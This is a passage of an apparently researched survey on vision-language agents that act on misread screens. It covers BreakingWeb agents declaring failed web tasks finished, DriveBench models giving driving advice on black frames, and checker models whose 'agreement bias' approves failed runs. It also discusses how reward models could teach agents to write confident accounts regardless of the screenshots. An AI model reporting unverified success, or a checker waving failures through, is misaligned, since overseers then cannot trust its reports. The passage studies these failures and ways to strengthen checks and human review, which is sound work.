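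4. **Write private items from a new source.** Models may have trained on public ones. Keeping items secret is not enough if they come from a familiar template, since fine-tuning on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates raised one model's blind score by 18.8 points.
5. **Repeat the runs.** The gain from training on CV-Bench's test set varied between about 13 and 18 points across reruns and ways of splitting the questions. Differences of a few points on a few hundred items mean little without this.
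6. **Report the parts, not a single total.** Give accuracy by type of question, the share of pairs with both images right, the effect of editing the relevant object and the rate at which the model repeats its own blind answer. On VQA-CP, one total let large gains on yes/no questions pass for better vision.

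## Agents that act on what they see, and the people and models that check them

An agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions. It chooses each action partly based on how it reads the current screen or camera view, so one misreading can affect every later step.

Take a computer-use agent, which operates a computer through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. A user asks it to save a report and email it to a colleague. At each step it goes through the same loop:

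1. The harness, the program that surrounds the model, captures the screen.
2. The harness gives the model this screenshot along with the user's goal, a record of earlier actions and any plan the model has written.
3. The model writes some reasoning and chooses an action, such as clicking "Save".
4. The harness carries out the click and captures the screen again.

The agent now faces an implicit visual question, which is whether the report saved. The new screenshot is the image V, and all the text in the context acts as the question Q. The prior P(A|Q) favours "yes" because the goal requires a saved report, the plan puts saving before emailing, and the last recorded action is a click on "Save". If the screen shows a message that the disk is full, the image contradicts the prior, and an agent that follows the prior will try to email a file that does not exist.

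### How the record comes to imply success

The wording of the record can strengthen this expectation. In *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which trains agents on screens drawn by image generators, the agent describes each action in one imperative sentence that includes the action's immediate purpose, such as "Click the search icon to open the search field". The agent writes this sentence before it clicks, so the record contains the same sentence whether the field opened or the click missed.

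Text also stays in the context longer than images, which take up many tokens. The AutoGUIWorld harness keeps screenshots for the five most recent steps and only the action descriptions for the five before those. The harness in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) also limits the number of recent frames while the text record keeps growing. It marks recent actions on the older frames to help the agent connect what it did with what changed. But once the frame with the disk warning is dropped, an agent that missed the warning has only a sentence implying that the report was saved.

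Neither report measures how often this misleads an agent. But an earlier section described how a model can stick to its previous reasoning when the image changes, and a long record of apparent successes could plausibly have a similar effect.

An agent that expects its click to work is usually right. If 96% of clicks work, the prior odds of success are 24 to 1, but a legible error message should easily outweigh them. When an agent wrongly believes it has succeeded, prior override is only one possible explanation. The screenshot may also be out of date, or the screen may not show the relevant state.

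### Computer-use agents that stop too early

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when a website behaves unexpectedly. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 pairs of tasks on seven websites. Each agent attempts a task once on the normal site and once after a change that a competent user could detect and work around, such as a temporary server error or a false "Saved" message. A program then checks the data stored on the site, so an agent gets no credit for merely claiming success.

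The changes lowered the pass rates of six agents that read the page's text by an average of 22.9 points. In 75% of the failures the researchers classified, the agent ended the run while a required change was missing. The researchers also tested three of the models with only screenshots.

| Model | Runs declared finished that had failed, page text | Runs declared finished that had failed, screenshots only |
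|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 65% |

These rates are for websites altered to cause trouble, not ordinary use. The screenshot agents were also weak on the normal sites, passing 10 to 34% of tasks. On the altered sites, they declared only 38 to 51% of their runs finished, and more often failed by getting stuck, for example by repeating the same click.

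One group of changes makes the site report success while leaving its stored data unchanged. The six text-reading agents failed 70% of these runs. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation and stopped at the fifth step without checking the order's status. It had passed the same task on the normal site.

The page supported the false belief, so this is not prior override in the strict sense. The agent could have corrected the belief by opening the order page, but not by looking more closely at the confirmation. Agents that read text also make this mistake often, so better vision alone is unlikely to prevent it.

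People handled the changes better than the agents did. On a subset of 140 tasks, their first-attempt pass rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4%. They still passed 85% of the tasks whose changes mainly require checking the result, while the six agents passed 20% to 41% of such tasks in the full benchmark.

Other studies describe related failures. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 88 of 335 failures to screen information that did not match the live interface. One agent's tool always reported a 1920 by 1080 pixel display, whatever the real size, so the model planned its clicks for the wrong screen size. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that went through a plausible series of menus and declared success without checking that the exported file existed.

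None of these studies distinguishes an agent that ignored a visible warning from one that never received it. A test could do so by keeping the goal and the record fixed, changing only the latest screenshot, and checking whether the next action changes.

### Driving advice without a view of the road

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on questions about traffic. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-answer pairs and 19,200 frames. The researchers showed 12 models clean frames, completely black frames, and frames with one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog or a failed camera. GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100 for correctness and quality of explanation.

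| Model and task | Clean | Corrupted | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o, prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, planning | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, prediction | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 |
| DriveLM 7B, planning | 68.7 | 67.6 | 65.2 |
| DriveLM 7B, prediction | 44.3 | 39.7 | 4.7 |

GPT-4o's planning advice scored almost as well without a view of the road as with one. Advice such as keeping a safe distance suits nearly any road, so a grader that rewards plausible answers will give it a good score. Qwen2-VL and DriveLM, a model trained for driving, also kept most of their planning scores without the view, but their scores fell sharply when they had to predict what other road users would do.

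Multiple-choice questions leave less room for generous grading. On questions about how an object was moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean frames and 59.5% with black frames. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%. The questions name the camera and the object's position in the frame, which can be enough for a good guess, so GPT-4o's result is partly due to a flaw in the questions. Other models did depend on the frames. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, fell from 55.0% with clean frames to 34.5% with black frames.

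A steady score on corrupted frames can also reflect real robustness. For example, GPT-4o correctly identified a bus and a pedestrian in a dark frame. But the corruptions did remove useful information, since people's scores for predicting the car's own behaviour fell from 69.5 to 54.1 on corrupted frames.

When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 13 points for dark frames and for failed cameras. Some models answered that they could not determine an object's movement. The researchers conclude that models can recognise a damaged image but rarely mention it unprompted. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts an honest "I can't tell" as a mistake, even though a car should slow down when its camera fails.

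The models in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier, and they answered questions about single frames rather than controlling a vehicle. The results show that a plausible driving explanation can hide the fact that a view is missing, but they don't show how often current systems would make a dangerous decision.

### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. It can ignore the scene and, for example, reach for a mug that is no longer on the table. It can also let the scene override the instruction, much as the models that Lietzow and colleagues tested said "blue" when asked what colour strawberries usually are.

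The earlier account of VQA training suggests how this could happen. Suppose that every training video of a certain table shows the robot picking up the bowl. The policy can then predict the movement from the view of the table alone, so it need not learn to use the instruction. It may still pick up the bowl when someone asks for the mug.

A policy with either problem could still have a high success rate on the familiar table. Researchers can test for both problems by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same, and by moving the object while keeping the instruction the same. A policy that makes the same movement in both tests has probably memorised it.

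### Illustration: silent errors in a 50-step task

Suppose 4% of an agent's steps lead to an unexpected screen, and in 20% of those cases the agent relies on what it expected to see instead of what the screen shows, without noticing. Vankadaru and DuTell found that open models followed the prior in 18 to 36% of conflicts, so the assumed 20% is near the low end of their range, but they tested strange pictures rather than computer screens.

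The chance of a silent error at any one step is 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8%. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵⁰ = 0.33

An agent that handles 99.2% of its steps correctly would make a silent error in a third of its tasks. The risk is 8% for a 10-step task and 55% for a 100-step task.

The formula treats the steps as independent, but one missed error may make the next more likely because the record now lists a failed step as a success. Not every silent error ruins the task, since the agent may discover the problem later, for instance when it cannot find the file to attach.

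### Checkers that approve failed runs

Developers often have a second model check an agent's work. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well VLMs do this on about 1,300 runs of web and desktop tasks. The checker received the task and the sequence of screenshots and actions, then labelled the run a success, a partial success or a failure. The researchers compared its labels with those from scripts that had access to the system's real state.

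| Checker | Failed runs caught | Failed runs caught, two-step method | Successful runs approved | Successful runs approved, two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve flawed behaviour "agreement bias". Stronger checkers had less of it, so the newest models may do better than the ones tested.

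The bias makes an approval less reliable than it seems. On the desktop tasks, where 22% of runs succeeded, a checker that reasoned step by step approved 97% of the successes and rejected 63% of the failures. Out of 1,000 runs, it would approve about 213 successes and 289 failures, so more than half of the approved runs would be failures.

Checkers showed this bias even when the input contained no text written by the agent, and even when agent and checker came from different model families. Some errors had more to do with the checker's standards than with its perception. For example, a checker approved an agent that was supposed to buy the cheapest product of some kind but had put the first search result in the cart. In a case closer to a prior overriding perception, a checker approved an answer that nothing in the run supported.

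Asking the checker several times and taking the majority verdict raised the share of failures caught on web tasks only from 47% to 48%. A single verdict on a failed web run was right about 48% of the time, so the majority verdict was unreliable too. Limiting the labels to "success" and "failure" lowered the share of failures caught to 36%.

The two-step method in the table works better. The checker first receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes what a good run should involve. It then judges the full run against its own description. This raised the share of caught failures by 8 to 25 percentage points across 14 model configurations, but it also made most checkers reject successful runs more often.

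Andrade and colleagues also let checkers intervene while agents worked. On web tasks, an ordinary checker raised the success rate from 45% to 46% and used 1.5 times the tokens of the agent alone. The two-step checker raised it to 54% with 2.2 times the tokens. In a simulated robot task with two parts, the robot completed both parts in 24% of attempts without a checker, 16% with the ordinary checker and 32% with the two-step one. The robot result comes from a single task, but it suggests a lenient checker can be worse than none.

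Developers can also use a checker's verdicts as rewards in training, but a reward model may itself rely on text instead of images. In the preference-training experiment described earlier, a small model learned about as much after researchers deleted every image. A reward model trained on similar pairs could learn to prefer a confident, orderly account of a run regardless of the screenshots. An agent trained on its scores would then learn to write such accounts. Developers can test for this by keeping the account and replacing the final screenshot with one from a failed run. The score should fall if the reward model is using the screenshot.

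### Illustration: adding a second checker

The agent in the earlier example misses 20% of unexpected screens. If a checker also misses 20%, and its errors are independent of the agent's, both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of these screens. But the checker may tend to miss the same screens as the agent, so the combined miss rate depends on how often the checker misses a screen that the agent has already missed.

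| Checker misses, among screens the agent missed | Unexpected screens missed by both | Chance of a silent error in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 4% | 8% |
| 60% | 12% | 21% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 20% | 33% |

The checker has the same overall miss rate in every row, so testing it alone would not show which row applies. Finding out would require testing it on the agent's actual misses.

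A checker is unlikely to be fully independent of the agent it checks. Both may receive the same outdated screenshot and misleading record, and models trained on similar data share many expectations. A checker from another developer may help somewhat, since Ma and colleagues found that models' blind answers often differ, but agreement bias persisted across model families. A different source of evidence should help more than a different model given the same screenshot.

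### Confirming that the image arrived

The least demanding check uses no model and runs in the harness, which can confirm before each call that the request contains an image, and that the image is not blank and was taken after the last action. Without this check, a screenshot lost between two programs may go unnoticed. *MIRAGE* warns that a model may then invent what the missing image shows and pass this on to other agents or into reports and clinical decisions.

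The harness should stop or try again when the image is missing. Merely telling the model that there is one attachment can backfire, as the Phantom-0 tests showed.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a harness that captures the target window 0.8 seconds after each successful input and returns the new image with the result. These waits add 40 seconds to a 50-step task, and a slow page may still not have changed after 0.8 seconds. The harness also marks the input as successful, but this only means that the click or keystroke reached its target. The mark is another line of text that can mislead an agent if it takes the mark as proof that the report saved.

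### Comparing answers with and without the image

A system can also run a blind test while it works. AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the companion study to *MIRAGE*, does this for heart diagnosis. It combines three models, which read electrocardiograms, ultrasound and magnetic resonance scans, with a coordinating program that checks their answers:

1. The program rephrases each question three times and compares the model's answers.
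2. It asks the question again without the image, and flags the answer if the model is similarly confident.
3. It computes a confidence score from the agreement between the rephrased questions and the difference that the image makes. A low score leads to a refusal or a warning.

AshleyLab reports that the system never gave a mirage answer, while GPT-5 Thinking gave one about 38% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think about 35%. According to *MIRAGE*, the three models still answer questions about missing images when used alone, so the protection comes from the comparison. The result concerns invented images and does not show how well the system handles a real scan that contradicts the prior.

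The protocol needs at least four model calls for each question. Rephrasing the question adds little protection against a strong prior, because the prior can produce the same wrong answer every time. The run without the image has to catch these errors.

That run also causes false alarms, because a correct answer often matches the prior. In the 50-step illustration, 96% of screens are as expected, so a rule that flagged every answer the model could also give without the image would flag nearly every step. A better check would measure how much the image changes the probability of the answer, and would be used only for steps that are hard to undo, such as a payment.

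### Describing the screen before reading the claim

A checking model that reads the agent's claim "I saved the report" before the screenshot starts with a strong prior that the report was saved. One could instead give it only the screenshot, ask which windows and messages are visible, and add the agent's claim afterwards. Each token the model generates depends only on what came before it, so the claim cannot influence a description written first.

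Andrade and colleagues use a related two-step method, but its first step produces criteria for success rather than a description of the final screen. The checker in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the screens before and after an action, which should help it detect when nothing changed. But it takes in the agent's stated intention and an earlier summary at the same time, so both can influence the comparison.

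Describing the screen first requires an extra call, and the description may leave out the detail that matters. This step also cannot remove agreement bias entirely, because the bias appeared even without any text from the agent.

### Records that do not depend on the screen

The best evidence that a report was saved is often the file itself. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* recommends checking the document rather than how the application displays it. In a case from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent claimed that it had turned on a computer's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The screenshots were inconclusive, so the checker inspected the system itself and found that the task had failed.

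Such a checker can cause problems of its own, because it acts on the system it is checking. In that case it opened the wrong window and had to close it. Read-only access would be safer where the system allows it.

Ordinary code can replace the second model for checking calculations and fixed procedures. *EchoMERIT* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check an agent that takes measurements from heart ultrasound. The programs make the agent retry, up to a limit, if it skips a step, and they refuse questions outside the system's scope. Code like this can catch a wrong formula, but probably not a measurement taken at the wrong place in a plausible image.

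A record must also be independent of the message that misled the agent. The forged confirmations in BreakingWeb came through the network, so saving the response would only have preserved the false claim. The checker has to read the stored order again. On other companies' websites, it may be able to see the data only through the screen. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) finds that giving a model a memory of earlier steps only partly recovers the state behind a screen.

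Checks written in advance also miss harm that nobody anticipated. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that adds unrequested items to a cart, and recommends a separate pass over the run to look for such side effects. In 18% of the text-reading agents' classified failures in BreakingWeb, the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone.

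### Sending unusual cases to people

People can investigate what a checker cannot settle, but their time is limited. Suppose the checker in the illustration wrongly flags 5% of ordinary screens. A 50-step task has 48 ordinary screens, so the checker raises an average of 2.4 false alarms per task. The agent makes an average of 0.4 silent errors per task, and a checker whose errors are independent of the agent's catches 0.32 of these. A reviewer would therefore see seven or eight false alarms for every real error, and might start to approve everything.

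Reviewing only irreversible steps reduces reviewers' workload. The agent's own uncertainty estimates are a poor way to choose which steps to review, since they don't register a warning the agent has overridden. Signals from outside the agent are better, such as a missing file or a screen that did not change after a click. Reviewing a small random sample of unflagged steps is also useful, because it is the only way to estimate how many errors none of the automatic checks caught.

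Reviewers should look at the screenshot and the stored data before they read the agent's explanation, which is weak evidence that the agent used the image. They will still make mistakes. People failed about a third of the altered BreakingWeb tasks on their first attempt and a quarter when they repeated the same tasks immediately afterwards.
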